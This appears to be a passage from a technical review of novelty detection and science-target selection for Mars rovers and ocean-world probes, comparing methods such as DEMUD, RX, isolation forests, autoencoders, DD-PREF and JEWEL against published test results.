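In the two-colour example, a single direction, along which red and infrared brightness rise together, accounts for most of the variation. PCA would rebuild the pixel at (1.5, 1.5) exactly and score it 0, while the oddly coloured pixel at (1.5, −1.5) would score 2.1. But a pixel at (5, 5), far brighter than anything in the record, would also score 0, because it lies along the same direction. RX would flag the odd colour too, but would give the bright pixel a score of 27.8.

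A fixed score can also put twenty pieces of the same strange rock at the top of the list. *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD* (Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues, 2013) addresses this with a method that updates its model after every choice. DEMUD (Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data) selects the item with the largest reconstruction error, adds it to its model of the uninteresting, and scores the remaining items again. "Uninteresting" here includes anything the user has already seen, however remarkable it was. Because DEMUD learns only what to ignore, it avoids what Tech Briefs calls "premature specialization", in which a system trained on a few good finds may keep looking for more of the same.

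The team tried DEMUD on an orbital image of Nili Fossae, a region of Mars, divided into 26,500 segments, each with 230 infrared brightness values. Only 18 segments contained magnesite, a carbonate that forms in the presence of water. DEMUD typically found one with its fifth selection, whereas random choice took 1,472 selections. Ranking the segments by their distance from the average took 7,227, because thousands of segments without magnesite lay farther from the average than those with it. A PCA model without updates found magnesite with its second selection when it kept two directions, but needed 209 selections when it kept eight. With eight directions, DEMUD needed nine selections.

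DEMUD also reports which features it failed to rebuild. For the magnesite, the largest errors were at wavelengths of 2.3 and 2.5 micrometres, where the mineral has absorption bands that help scientists identify it. The model rebuilt a third band, at 1.9 micrometres, almost perfectly. That band occurs throughout the scene, and DEMUD had learned it from its first four selections.

### Isolation and local contrast

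An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an observation from the rest. The algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a random threshold within the range of that feature's values, and divides the observations there. It continues until the observation is alone, then repeats with new random cuts. The fewer cuts an observation needs on average, the more novel it is. Suppose ten rocks have brightnesses spread from 0.40 to 0.45 and an eleventh has a brightness of 0.85. A random threshold between 0.40 and 0.85 has an 89% chance of falling in the gap, which isolates the eleventh rock in one cut.

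Local RX applies the RX formula within one image. In a version that JPL tested for Curiosity, each pixel's background is the 16 pixels inside the 5 × 5 square centred on it but outside the central 3 × 3 square. In a grey image, the pixel's score is the squared difference between its value and the background's average, divided by the background's variance. The software then averages the scores of all the pixels in a target's image. A thin bright vein scores high because it contrasts with the rock around it, even if the rover has already photographed a hundred veins, so local RX measures contrast and not novelty in the strict sense.

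### A test on 28 sols

*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) compared PCA, DEMUD, RX, local RX and the isolation forest on navigation images that Curiosity had taken for AEGIS. The team collected 6,005 candidate targets that Rockster had outlined between sols 1343 and 2578, leaving out any smaller than 100 pixels.

Francis, who had also worked on AEGIS, supplied the reference labels. He marked 108 targets, all from sol 1703 or earlier, that Curiosity's scientists might have considered novel or interesting and that hadn't appeared in earlier navigation pictures. The targets included light veins, unusually dark material and rough textures.

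On 28 sols, the picture contained at least one marked target. For each of these sols, the software ranked the new candidates using all the targets from earlier sols as its record, except with local RX, which doesn't use one. The team counted how many marked targets were in the top two, since AEGIS usually has the resources to measure only one or two. The highest possible score was 54 rather than 56 because two pictures had only one marked target.

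The researchers also described each target in three ways. The first was a 64 × 64 pixel image, which gives 4,096 brightness values. The second was seven statistics, such as the average and the spread, for all the pixels in a box around the target. The third was nine features that AEGIS already computes from the target's outline, including brightness, area, ruggedness and eccentricity. Three combinations of method and description were impossible. RX couldn't use the pixel values, because it can't invert its covariance matrix when there are more features than earlier targets. Local RX needs actual pixels, so it couldn't use the other two descriptions.

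| Method | Pixel values | Brightness statistics | Brightness and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| RX | – | 21 | 32 |
| Local RX | 33 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |

AEGIS, which ranks targets by how well they match a signature, found 23 of the marked targets, while random choice found an average of 14.5 over ten trials. The isolation forest did best, finding 34, or 63% of the maximum. Using their best features, all five methods beat AEGIS. Using the brightness statistics, the isolation forest equalled AEGIS and RX did worse.

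The results are good evidence that a novelty score finds more novel targets than a signature designed for something else, but much weaker evidence for choosing one novelty score over another. The five methods' best results differ by only two targets, and the team identified the best features for each method on the same 28 sols it used for the final scores. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection in Planetary Imaging* reports an earlier run with three scenes, in which local RX ranked first, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS.

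Random choice did fairly well because novel targets were common in these pictures. Its 14.5 successes in 56 picks imply that about a quarter of the candidates were labeled novel. The test also left out every sol with nothing novel in view, although a ranking would still have put some target first. For such cases, Wagstaff and colleagues suggest a threshold, so that a novel target would replace the one that best matches the signature only if its score were high enough. They also suggest measuring one target of each kind after a drive.

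### Same picture, different rocks

The picture from sol 1683 shows how much a result can depend on the features used. Rockster had outlined 11 targets, and Francis had marked two of them because they showed plate-like exposures of eroded layers. In the example Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate, PCA and DEMUD ranked one of these first, and local RX ranked the other first. RX, the isolation forest and AEGIS each ranked an unmarked target first. The isolation forest's top two targets were both marked ones when it used the brightness and shape features, but neither was when it used pixel values.

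The isolation forest cuts on one feature at a time, and a single pixel out of 4,096 carries very little information about a rock. Area or ruggedness describes the whole target, so a random cut on one of those is much more likely to separate an unusual rock from the others. PCA combines all the pixels, which may be why it did slightly better with them. The brightness statistics gave the lowest score for every method that used them except DEMUD. These statistics contain no information about shape, and they include any soil inside the box around the rock.

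The choice of features also mattered for ordinary photographs. *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets* (2018) compared how quickly DEMUD found new classes of object when it worked from pixels, counts of local image patterns, or the outputs of a neural network trained to recognise objects. In a test with 20 classes, DEMUD found new ones fastest using the neural network's outputs.

Methods with nearly equal scores often chose different targets. With pixel values, PCA and DEMUD agreed on 55 of their 56 picks, as expected, since they use the same error formula. Local RX scored about the same as both but shared only 31 picks with PCA and 32 with DEMUD. Of the nine targets the team describes that only local RX chose, three contained veins, two had rough surfaces and four showed layers. Of six targets that PCA and DEMUD chose but local RX did not, only one contained a vein. A small bright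 vein fills few of a target's pixels, so it adds little to the total reconstruction error, but it stands out clearly from the pixels beside it. A rover with time for two measurements might therefore find more by measuring the top target from each of two methods that disagree than the top two from either.

The score also depends on which earlier targets a new one is compared with. Francis marked plate-like layers on sol 1683 and again on sol 1685, when they were no longer new. A score based on every earlier target should fall as such layers become familiar, although scientists may want several measurements of them before losing interest. In a later study, the team sometimes compared new targets only with recent ones, such as those from the previous 20 sols. Then a kind of rock that the rover last saw a month ago can count as novel again.

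### High scores for unusable targets

Some picks counted as mistakes only because Francis had considered more than novelty. On sol 1685, several methods chose the two targets he had marked, but some also chose a third with the same plate-like layers. Wagstaff and colleagues accept the third as a valid novel target, but it was farther from the rover and partly hidden by sand, so ChemCam's laser would probably have hit sand. The novelty score leaves out the chance of hitting the rock, which a geologist looking at the picture considers without having to list it as a criterion.

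For sol 1400, Francis had marked a piece of notably pale bedrock, which PCA and AEGIS both chose. But the novelty methods also gave high ranks to four outlines in which Rockster appears to have merged several rocks into one. The merged outlines probably had feature values unlike those of any real rock, so their high ranks came from segmentation errors rather than anything unusual on Mars. Ranking by a signature for bright outcrop would not reward an outline for being strange.

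Rockster can also prevent a discovery by failing to draw an outline. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues revisited sol 637, when Curiosity photographed two large iron meteorites, Lebanon and Littleton. None of the methods picked the meteorites in the grey navigation picture, at least partly because Rockster hadn't outlined them. Even people find them hard to see in that picture. In a colour picture from three sols later, every method's top pick was on a meteorite. In another scene from the study, full of prominent veins, most methods chose similar targets in grey and in colour.

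In both scenes, some methods also picked parts of the rover in the greyscale images. A mask prevents most such choices on Mars, as it does for AEGIS, but someone has to anticipate what the mask should cover.

### Colour pictures and autoencoders

Curiosity's Mastcam, the colour camera on its mast, can photograph a scene through six narrow filters, from visible light to the near infrared. Some novelties are odd in shape and others only in colour. *Comparison of Novelty Detection Methods for Multispectral Images from the Mastcam Instrument* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2019) tests which methods detect which kind. The team examined small versions of 477 of these pictures and found novel geology in 156. They trained four methods on 64-by-64-pixel tiles of typical ground and tested them on 1,302 typical tiles and 237 novel ones.

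The first two methods were RX and PCA. The third, an autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Training minimizes the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and the remaining difference is the novelty score. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can learn curved and layered relationships between pixels. The fourth method, a generative adversarial network, trains one network to produce convincing images and another to tell them from real ones.

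Thirteen of the autoencoder's 15 highest-ranked tiles were novel, compared with 4 of RX's. Only 11% of RX's top 200 tiles were novel, less than the 15% expected from a random draw. Judging by its false alarms, RX seemed to be reacting to sudden colour changes from JPEG compression. Such artefacts can be very unlike earlier observations but have no scientific value.

Kerner and her co-authors published a fuller version, *Comparison of novelty detection methods for multispectral images in rover-based planetary exploration* (2020). They found that the best method depends on the kind of novelty. RX and autoencoders trained to preserve an image's structure could detect odd shapes that the other methods missed. PCA, the adversarial network and autoencoders trained to minimise squared error were better suited to detecting odd colours.

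Stefanuk and Skonieczny (2022) quote RX's results from that comparison in *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders*. RX's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.72 overall, against 0.5 for a random ranking. It was 0.97 for meteorites but 0.22 for veins, so RX would usually rank a typical tile as more novel than one with a vein. An average over all classes can hide the fact that a detector would steer a rover away from something its scientists want.

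Their own study used the updated set of tiles, testing on 430 novel and 426 typical ones. The rover itself created four of the eight classes of novelty: drill holes, piles of dumped powder, broken rocks and spots brushed clean of dust. They compared a standard convolutional autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a fixed code.

The variational autoencoder had an overall AUC of 0.70, the best after RX's 0.72. The researchers set RX aside because they also wanted a method for three-colour pictures of the Moon. The paper reports the 0.70 as an improvement of more than 7% on the state of the art, which it takes to be an earlier autoencoder with an AUC of 0.65. The variational autoencoder was also more even across classes than the standard one, with an AUC of 0.69 for veins against 0.42.

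The variational autoencoder's rebuilt images were visibly blurred, with about twice the error of the standard autoencoder's. Blur can help, because a network that rebuilds everything well will also rebuild a meteorite well, leaving little error to flag it. Stefanuk and Skonieczny argue that the best encoding keeps only the dominant features of typical ground. To detect novelty, the network only has to rebuild typical images better than novel ones, even if it rebuilds both badly.

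To evaluate a detector that decides what to transmit, they propose measuring its precision on as many images as the link can carry. If a rover could send only 15% of the test images, or 128 tiles, 88% of those the standard autoencoder chose would be novel. But half the test images were novel, and precision falls when novel images are rarer. At one of their suggested thresholds, the autoencoder is 10.7 times as likely to flag a novel image as a typical one. If half of all images are novel, about 91% of the flagged images will be novel. That falls to 36% if one image in twenty is novel, and to about 10% if one in a hundred is.

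### Heat maps for Curiosity's planners

Novelty scores can also help people decide which pictures to look at first. Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis*, adapted RX for use in the hours between the arrival of Curiosity's data and the deadline for its next commands. They computed the background from the pixels of about 900 archived filter sequences. The software scores each pixel of a new sequence and displays the scores as a heat map that is bright where the combination of filter values is unusual. The team chose RX because analysts can easily understand its scores, although other methods had done better on veins, bedrock, broken rocks and loose rocks.

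The heat maps highlighted veins and a pile of drill powder, which the planners would almost certainly have noticed themselves. More usefully, they also highlighted a thin ring around one rock that was almost invisible in the ordinary colour picture and faint in two infrared filters. Members of the science team suspected that the ring was just brighter dust lying against the rock, so the difference, though real, may not have revealed anything about the rock's composition.

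Ranking whole sequences was harder than highlighting parts of them. Averaging the scores of all pixels would hide a small vein, so Horton and colleagues ranked each sequence by its highest-scoring pixel. The top-scoring pixels were usually on parts of the rover. Moving shadows also scored high because they shift between exposures as the camera changes filters, leaving a false rainbow in the combined data. Sky and sand mostly came last, which matches what planners care about. Better masks would remove some of the false alarms, and software that learns from a user's choices could rank familiar ones lower.

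The researchers didn't measure whether the heat maps saved time or led to any discovery. They point out that nobody can assemble a test set of undiscovered novelties, so they proposed timing staff with and without the maps. They had not yet connected the system to the software that Curiosity's camera team uses each day. JPL's summary lists the methods as deployed for operational planning, but in the paper the researchers describe only promising examples and say that integration would need stronger justification.

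### Newer detectors and flight computers

In *VAD4Space*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tried seven newer methods on the same Mastcam tiles. These methods take their features from a neural network already trained on other images, so the test could use only the three ordinary colour channels. PatchCore did best, with an AUC of 0.81 on the balanced test. It stores a selection of feature vectors from small patches of typical images and scores each new patch by its distance from the nearest stored vector.

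The team then made novel images 5% of the test set. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.80, but a measure of average precision fell from 0.75 to 0.16. Rarity is again the cause, since a good ranking can still yield mostly ordinary images when so few are novel.

Making 5% of the training images novel too did more damage, lowering PatchCore's AUC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the fall to PatchCore's memory, because once it has stored patches from a vein or a drill hole, later ones no longer differ much from the stored patches. PaDiM fits an average and covariance matrix at each position in the image and uses the same distance as RX. Its AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. On orbital images of the Moon, where craters were the anomalies, PatchCore's performance barely dropped.

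A working rover's record will contain earlier novelties unless people keep removing them. Part of PatchCore's failure is how a novelty score should behave, since the second meteorite is less novel than the first. The benchmark labels every meteorite as an anomaly, however many the software has already seen, so it is closer to a list of things scientists value than to a test of novelty.

None of these Mars tests ran on a flight computer. When Wagstaff and colleagues wrote in 2020, AEGIS had 16 megabytes of memory on a processor running at 133 megahertz, and they planned to measure speed and memory next. In the 2026 study, PatchCore took 28 milliseconds per image, but on a desktop processor with a clock about 28 times as fast as that of AEGIS's processor. It also needed 17.4 megabytes, more than the 16 available to AEGIS, while PaDiM needed 10.7. Memory use also varies widely among older methods.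 A PCA model with ten directions for 4,096 pixels takes about 0.16 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the full covariance matrix that RX would need takes 67.

Anomaly detectors that look for faults in the spacecraft itself are closer to being used in flight. *Hera AI FDIR* (Malek, 2025) describes one for Hera, an asteroid mission launched in October 2024. The detector runs on a radiation-tolerant LEON 3 processor and monitors the currents, speeds and temperatures of the wheels that turn the spacecraft. Hera had no flight data when the research began, so the developers first trained the detector on data from another spacecraft, Mars Express. A rover at a new landing site would also start without local data, and almost everything could look novel for its first few days.

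## Choosing a set of observations within a budget

A rover that transmits its ten highest-scoring pictures may transmit ten pictures of the same rock. The software scores each picture separately, so all ten get similar scores even though the tenth adds very little to the others. Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton (2010), in *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets*, call this the portfolio effect, in which the value of a set differs from the sum of the values of its items. A set can also be worth more than that sum. For example, a close-up of a rock is more useful with a wide view that shows where the rock lies, even if the wide view would rank low by itself.

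Ranking by novelty doesn't solve the problem. DEMUD avoids repeats, but its formula doesn't favour typical rocks. Scientists who received observations of only the oddest rocks from a drive would know how varied the region can be, but not what most of it is made of.

### One typical rock from each group

OASIS, the JPL system that combined image analysis with an onboard planner, used representative sampling to cover the ordinary rocks. In *OASIS*, Castano, Estlin and colleagues point out that a uniform sample of images would favour the most common kind of rock and might leave out rarer ones. Suppose a rover passes 100 rocks, of which 90 are grey, 8 layered and 2 pale. If it picks ten at random, it has an 81% chance of missing both pale ones.

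The software first sorts the rocks into groups with k-means, an algorithm it also uses for one of its novelty scores. It then gives a high priority to the image containing the rock nearest the centre of each group, whereas that novelty score favours outliers.

Scientists influence the groups by weighting the features. Brightness and texture usually separate types of rock, while size matters more if the team is studying how wind or water sorts stones by size as it carries them. The software can choose the number of groups by cross-validation, which tries different numbers and checks how well the resulting groups fit rocks left out of the calculation.

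A rock near the centre of its group is typical only in the features the software computes, so a plain block and a layered one may fall into the same group, and the rover will send whichever is closer to the average. One rock per group also shows which kinds are present but not how common each one is. Along with its ranked list of images, OASIS produces a summary table of all the rocks found on a drive (Castano, Judd and colleagues, 2005, *Current Results from a Rover Science Data Analysis System*), but the table is a poor guide to how common each kind is because the rock finder misses many rocks.

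### Spreading measurements over separate outcrops

DOTS (Diverse Onboard Target Selection) spreads measurements over separate patches of ground. Doran and colleagues developed it after studying Curiosity's work at Pahrump Hills, where the team drove the rover around an area of exposed rock several times. The first pass used pictures and laser measurements to give an overview, which helped the team decide where to drill and do other slow work later. For such an overview, one measurement on each of five outcrops is usually worth more than five on the same outcrop.

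DOTS starts from a probability map such as TextureCam's. It blurs the map so that large patches score higher than small ones, then picks the pixel with the highest value, unless that value is below a set threshold. To avoid choosing the same patch again, it considers every path from each pixel to the target and finds the lowest map value on each path. The highest of these minimums is the pixel's link to the target, *L*. A path across solid outcrop has high values all the way, while a path that crosses sand has a low value somewhere. DOTS then updates the blurred map *S* and picks again:

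*S* ← *S* × (1 − *L*)

Suppose the first target has a value of 0.90. Another point on the same outcrop has a value of 0.85, and the lowest value along the best path between them is 0.80, so the point's new value is 0.85 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.17. A separate outcrop has a value of 0.60, but every path to it crosses sand with a value of 0.10, so its new value is 0.60 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54 and it becomes the second target.

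Doran and colleagues illustrate the method with a single picture, in which DOTS placed its five targets on different pieces of grey rock that the rover's wheels had just broken. One picture can't show how often the method works. DOTS also spreads its targets by position alone, as a stand-in for chemical variety. It treats five slabs of the same mudstone as five different places, and it may take only one measurement from a continuous outcrop whose chemistry changes along its length.

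OnRAMP, a companion tool, chooses the points for a row of laser shots. ChemCam's mast points more accurately if it keeps turning in the same direction, so each new point must lie above and to the left of the last one, by at least a minimum distance. The value of the best five-point row starting at any pixel is that pixel's value plus the value of the best four-point row that can follow it. The software can therefore start with single points and build up to the best row without checking every possible row. This method requires that the value of a row be the sum of its points' values, which is no longer true when one observation can make another redundant.

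### Depth and diversity in one formula

desJardins and Wagstaff (2005), in *DD-PREF*, introduced a language for stating preferences about whole sets. For each feature *f*, a scientist gives a quality function that rates every possible value from 0 to 1, a desired diversity *d* between 0 (all the same) and 1 (evenly spread), and a weight. A rover scientist might ask for images that are 50 to 80% rock, with a diversity of 0.8 and a weight of 1.

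The depth of a set is the average quality of its items, with the features weighted as the scientist asked. Its diversity match compares the diversity the scientist wanted with *div*, the diversity the set has:

diversity match = 1 − (*d* − *div*)²

The formula averages this over the features, using the same weights, and combines the two parts:

*V* = (1 − α) × depth + α × diversity match

When α is 0, the best set consists of the items with the highest individual scores, and when α is 1, it depends only on the spread of values.

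The method measures diversity by sorting a set's values and checking how evenly they are spaced between the lowest and the highest. Five images with 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54% rock get a perfect diversity of 1 although they are almost the same, while a set of four images with 10% and one with 90% gets 0 despite its much wider range. Wagstaff and colleagues mention an alternative that measures evenness over the feature's whole possible range. The following example uses that alternative because the original measure gives every pair of different values the same score.

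Suppose a rover can send two of three images. Image A is 90% rock, image B is 80% rock, and image C, a wider view, is 30% rock. The scientists rate each image by its share of rock, want a diversity of 1 and set α to 0.5. For a pair with shares *v*₁ ≤ *v*₂, the diversity is 1 − *v*₁² − (1 − *v*₂)².

| Pair | Depth | Diversity | Diversity match | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
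| A and C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

A and B are the two best images individually, but they make the worst pair. The rover would send them only if α were below about 0.38, so the scientists' choice of α determines whether it sends the wider view.

Checking every set soon becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 images from 100. The search algorithm, DD-Select, starts with one image and repeatedly adds whichever image gives the set the highest value. It does this from every possible starting image and keeps the best result. Choosing 10 images from 100 this way takes 85,500 evaluations. This greedy search can miss the best set, but Wagstaff and colleagues report that it comes close in practice.

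The language treats each feature separately, so a geologist cannot use it to ask for dark rocks only when they are also smooth.

### Preferences learned from example sets

Few scientists could say whether they want a diversity of 0.6 or 0.8, so *Learning User Preferences for Sets of Objects* (desJardins, Eaton and Wagstaff, 2006) presents a method that learns from example sets people supply. For each feature, the software places a small bell curve on every value in the examples and adds the curves up, so values that occur often get a high quality score. The desired diversity is the average diversity of the example sets. An optimiser then finds the weights that bring the examples' scores as close as possible to 1. The method doesn't learn α, so someone still has to set it.

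Treating frequency as a sign of quality can lead an explorer to undervalue rare features. If only one picture in fifty shows layered rock, few example sets will contain any, and the software may give layers a low quality even if the scientists chose every layered picture they saw. Wagstaff and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because the method considers only the pictures people chose, not all those available to them.

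The researchers first tested the method on artificial blocks, using true preferences they had written. Selection with the learned preferences matched 67 to 85% of the blocks selected with the true ones, compared with 10% expected by chance. The software was less accurate at learning how much weight to give each property. In a tower-building task, it gave a block's storage location as much weight as its size or colour, although location was irrelevant.

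The test closest to exploration used 100 greyscale images that a rover had taken during field trials on Earth. A trained classifier estimated how much of each image was sky, rock, rock layers, light soil, dark soil or shadow. Two geologists and four non-experts each chose the best set of five images from every batch of 20. The software learned from four of a person's sets, then picked five images from the remaining batch.

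At the best α for each person, 40 to 60% of the software's picks matched the non-experts' own choices, and 36 to 44% matched the geologists', or about two images out of five. Random picks would match 25% of the time. These rates are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same images to find the best α and to measure the matches. But counting matches can be too strict, because two different images may be almost equally good.

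Mixing depth and diversity usually gave the most matches, although one geologist cared much more about depth. The geologists preferred pictures with little sky, while the non-experts tended to choose landscapes. When the researchers scored 1,000 random sets with each person's learned preferences, the average correlation was 0.76 between non-experts, 0.67 between the two geologists and 0.58 between a geologist and a non-expert. A rover trained on volunteers' choices would therefore be a poor substitute for one trained by its own science team.

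A year later, the same people compared their earlier sets with random sets and sets from DD-Select, without knowing which were their own. One geologist now preferred random sets to his own. He explained that such choices depend heavily on the context in which a picture was taken, and the researchers concluded that his preferences had probably changed. Without him, the average scores were 0.58 for sets chosen by depth alone, 0.52 for sets that weighted depth and diversity equally, and 0.44 for random sets, where 1 meant that a set was as good as the person's own.

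Wagstaff and colleagues rank the mixed sets first overall, but depth alone is slightly ahead in these averages. The differences are also small compared with the standard deviations, which are all above 0.4. Only the matches with people's original choices, not the follow-up, therefore support including diversity.

### Ordering the downlink from an ocean world

The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor is a JPL prototype with six instruments for finding microscopic life in water from moons such as Europa and Enceladus. In *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023) estimate that such a suite could produce 10,000 times more raw data than a mission could send. A 20-second video from its holographic microscope takes up 1.26 gigabytes. At 34 kilobits per second, the rate planned for one Enceladus mission concept, sending it would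 take almost three and a half days.

Software called HELM shrinks the video by a factor of about 1,900, so the same link could carry the result in under three minutes. HELM tracks every particle it can and estimates the probability that each one is swimming rather than drifting. It keeps the tracks, some small pictures of the particles and a single image that uses colour to show when each part of the scene changed most. If the gap is 10,000-fold, these summaries would still add up to about five times what the link could carry, so the lander would have to choose among them.

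HELM gives each video a utility score based on its five best tracks:

*U* = (*P*₁*l*₁ + … + *P*₅*l*₅) / 5*n*

*P* is the probability that a particle is swimming, *l* is the length of its track in frames, and *n* is the length of the whole video. This formula favours groups over single organisms. One certain swimmer in view throughout scores 0.2, while five particles with probabilities of 0.4 together score 0.4. Wronkiewicz and colleagues assume that if a properly concentrated sample contains life, it will contain more than one organism.

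A program called JEWEL then decides the order of transmission. Each video also has a data quality score *Q* and a list of nine numbers that describe the sizes, speeds and displacements of its particles. From these lists, JEWEL computes *s*, the video's similarity to the most similar one already sent, and adjusts the utility:

adjusted utility = *U* × *Q* × (1 − α*s*)

JEWEL sends the video with the highest result, then recalculates the results for the remaining videos. Suppose it has just sent a video of swimming bacteria. Video B has a utility of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.9 to the sent video, while video C has a utility of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1. Both have perfect data quality. With α at 1, B's result is 0.07 and C's is 0.27, so JEWEL sends C next. With α at 0.5, B's result is 0.385 and C's is 0.285, so it sends B next.

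Because JEWEL multiplies utility by the other factors, a video with no utility ranks last however strange it is. DD-PREF adds depth and diversity, so an unusual item can still be selected. HELM would not raise the priority of an alien microbe that didn't swim. The microbe would need a high score from another instrument, such as the microscope that detects fluorescence, or a request from a scientist on Earth to see more.

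The researchers ranked 41 laboratory videos by HELM's utility scores and compared this ranking with one calculated by applying the same formula to tracks that people had labelled. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.529. If there were no ties, this means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 76% of all pairs of videos. Because both rankings used the same formula, the test measures how well HELM tracks and classifies particles, not whether scientists would rank the videos that way.

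Some crowded videos scored too high because HELM found many particles with a middling probability of swimming, and five doubtful tracks can add up to a high score. In a video with ten real swimmers, HELM broke some of the tracks into pieces and scored the video too low. Wronkiewicz and colleagues consider a false alarm harmless if real evidence also reaches Earth, but think it could make the mission fail if it is sent instead of that evidence.

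They also compared three ways of ordering the 41 videos. Ranking by utility alone filled the top ten with laboratory samples of swimming bacteria, several of them very similar. Ranking by diversity alone brought in natural samples from Newport Beach, California, which contained large, fast particles. Balancing the two included some of each. These results show that α works as intended, but not which setting a science team would learn the most from.

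The prototype had a harder test during a week at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California. Several hours of holographic video contained only two unmistakable swimmers, in view for 12 seconds. Scientists found both in about ten minutes by looking through the summary images. The water held so many particles that HELM had trouble tracking them, so the summaries helped more than the automatic detection did. A lander that used the same faulty tracks to rank its videos, and sent only the top few, might not have sent the footage of either swimmer.

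Mission staff can correct JEWEL's choices by sorting observations into priority bins, which JEWEL empties in order, or by changing a utility score by hand. According to JPL's *Onboard Science Autonomy*, scientists can also request different data or change the algorithm that selects it. The suite's mass spectrometer has similar software, described in *Autonomous CE Mass-Spectra Examination (ACME) for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS)*, that rates observations by their utility, their difference from earlier ones and the presence of target compounds.

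### From a score to a change of plan

A high score affects a rover's route only if other software acts on it. In OASIS, when the image analysis finds an interesting rock, it sends the planner a message called a science alert. One type, "stop and call home", makes the rover stay where it is, drop every activity that isn't critical and wait to send its data. Another type requests more measurements, and the rover may leave its path to get closer to the rock.

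Castano and colleagues treat a request for measurements as an optional goal with a priority on a linear scale. If the software is looking for a target signature, a rock that matches it more closely gets a higher priority. A planner called CASPER then saves a copy of the current plan and tries to add the new observation, along with any driving or turning it needs. It checks that the rover has enough time, power and memory, and that the new plan still includes every mandatory goal from the ground team. If the plan passes these checks and has a higher overall score than the old one, the rover adopts it. If CASPER can't find such a plan within a time limit, it restores the copy.

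A request for measurements therefore can't displace even a routine observation that the ground team has made mandatory, however promising the rock looks. This protects the team's plan, but a rover with a full schedule can then do little to follow up on what it finds.

JPL tested the whole sequence with a research rover called FIDO in the Mars Yard, an outdoor test area. Most of the rocks there were dark, so the team brought in white ones and told the software to look for those. Over ten runs the rover came within range of 40 targets. It detected 85% of them, with no false alarms. The researchers also give the number detected as 36, but 85% of 40 is 34, which matches the six misses they describe. Those six rocks had each appeared in only one or two images. In a typical run, finding the rocks took 53 seconds per image, and planning a response took about six seconds on a much faster computer.

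White rocks on dark ground are easy to detect, so these runs show that the parts work together but provide little evidence of how well the system chooses rocks. OASIS also couldn't recognise a rock when it saw it again from another angle. CASPER would account for the time and power each measurement needed, but it could still receive two views of one rock as two separate opportunities.

### Stating intent and reconstructing choices

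Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, studied what tools people on Earth would need to work with such a planner. They imagined a mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where a spacecraft might detect a plume while mapping the surface and have to decide whether to interrupt the mapping. They designed mock-ups of these tools and tried them with operators and scientists at JPL. They judged the tools suitable, although the study was qualitative and its results preliminary.

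In this design, scientists state their intent as campaigns. Each campaign contains goals, measures of progress and the relationships between goals, such as which has priority. The team also estimates what might vary, including how many plumes will appear and how long each activity will take. Scientists may ask for more than the spacecraft can do, as long as they rank their goals so that the least important ones drop out first. Current missions don't record the relationships between goals explicitly, and teams usually work them out in discussion, but for an onboard planner the team must write them down before the flyby begins.

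Measures of progress can bring back the problem of repeated observations. In one example, a campaign is complete after the spacecraft has observed ten plumes, and each plume adds 10%. The tenth plume counts as much as the first, so scientists who wanted to see different kinds of plume would need another measure.

Before sending the goals, the team runs up to thousands of simulations to see how the spacecraft might act on them. For instance, adding a goal to watch one plume might reduce the share of simulations in which two other observations both take place. Scientists can change the priorities if they dislike the likely outcomes, which is easier than foreseeing the effect of every priority in advance.

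After a flyby, the team has to work out what the spacecraft did and why. The data that would explain its choices, such as the images it searched for plumes, compete with scientific data for downlink. Castano and colleagues propose software that would fill the gaps by combining the data that do arrive with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its decision-making.

Suppose the models predict a visible plume on 30% of passes, and the detector finds 80% of visible plumes and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other passes (the numbers are illustrative). After one report of no plume, there is still an 8% chance that the spacecraft missed one. Ten such reports in a row would occur only about 4% of the time if the models were right. The team would then have good reason to check whether the detector's threshold is too high, the camera's settings are wrong, or plumes are rarer than expected.

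## Information gain and curiosity as objectives

The team in the plume example could suspect a faulty detector because its models gave a probability for each possible report. An explorer can also use this kind of model to choose its measurements. The software estimates how much measuring a rock would improve the model, rather than scoring the rock by its match to a signature or its difference from earlier rocks. Roboticists call several objectives of this kind "curiosity". Their formulas differ, and some reward an explorer for observing random noise.

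### What counts as learning

The simplest objective is *prediction error*. The software predicts an observation, makes it, and scores it by how wrong the prediction was. If the prediction is a probability *p*(*x*) for each possible observation *x*, the usual score is:

*e*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*)

An observation with a predicted probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth scores 3 bits. Computing the score requires only a model that predicts observations. The reconstruction errors of PCA and autoencoders are closely related to this score.

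*Learning progress* rewards improvement in the predictions instead of the error itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991. If *E* is the average prediction error on one kind of observation, then:

progress = *E*(before training on the new data) − *E*(after)

This requires a model that keeps learning during the mission, and enough similar observations to measure its error twice.

*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation shifts the probabilities of a set of hypotheses *h*:

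*S*(*x*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *x*) log₂ [*P*(*h* | *x*) / *P*(*h*)]

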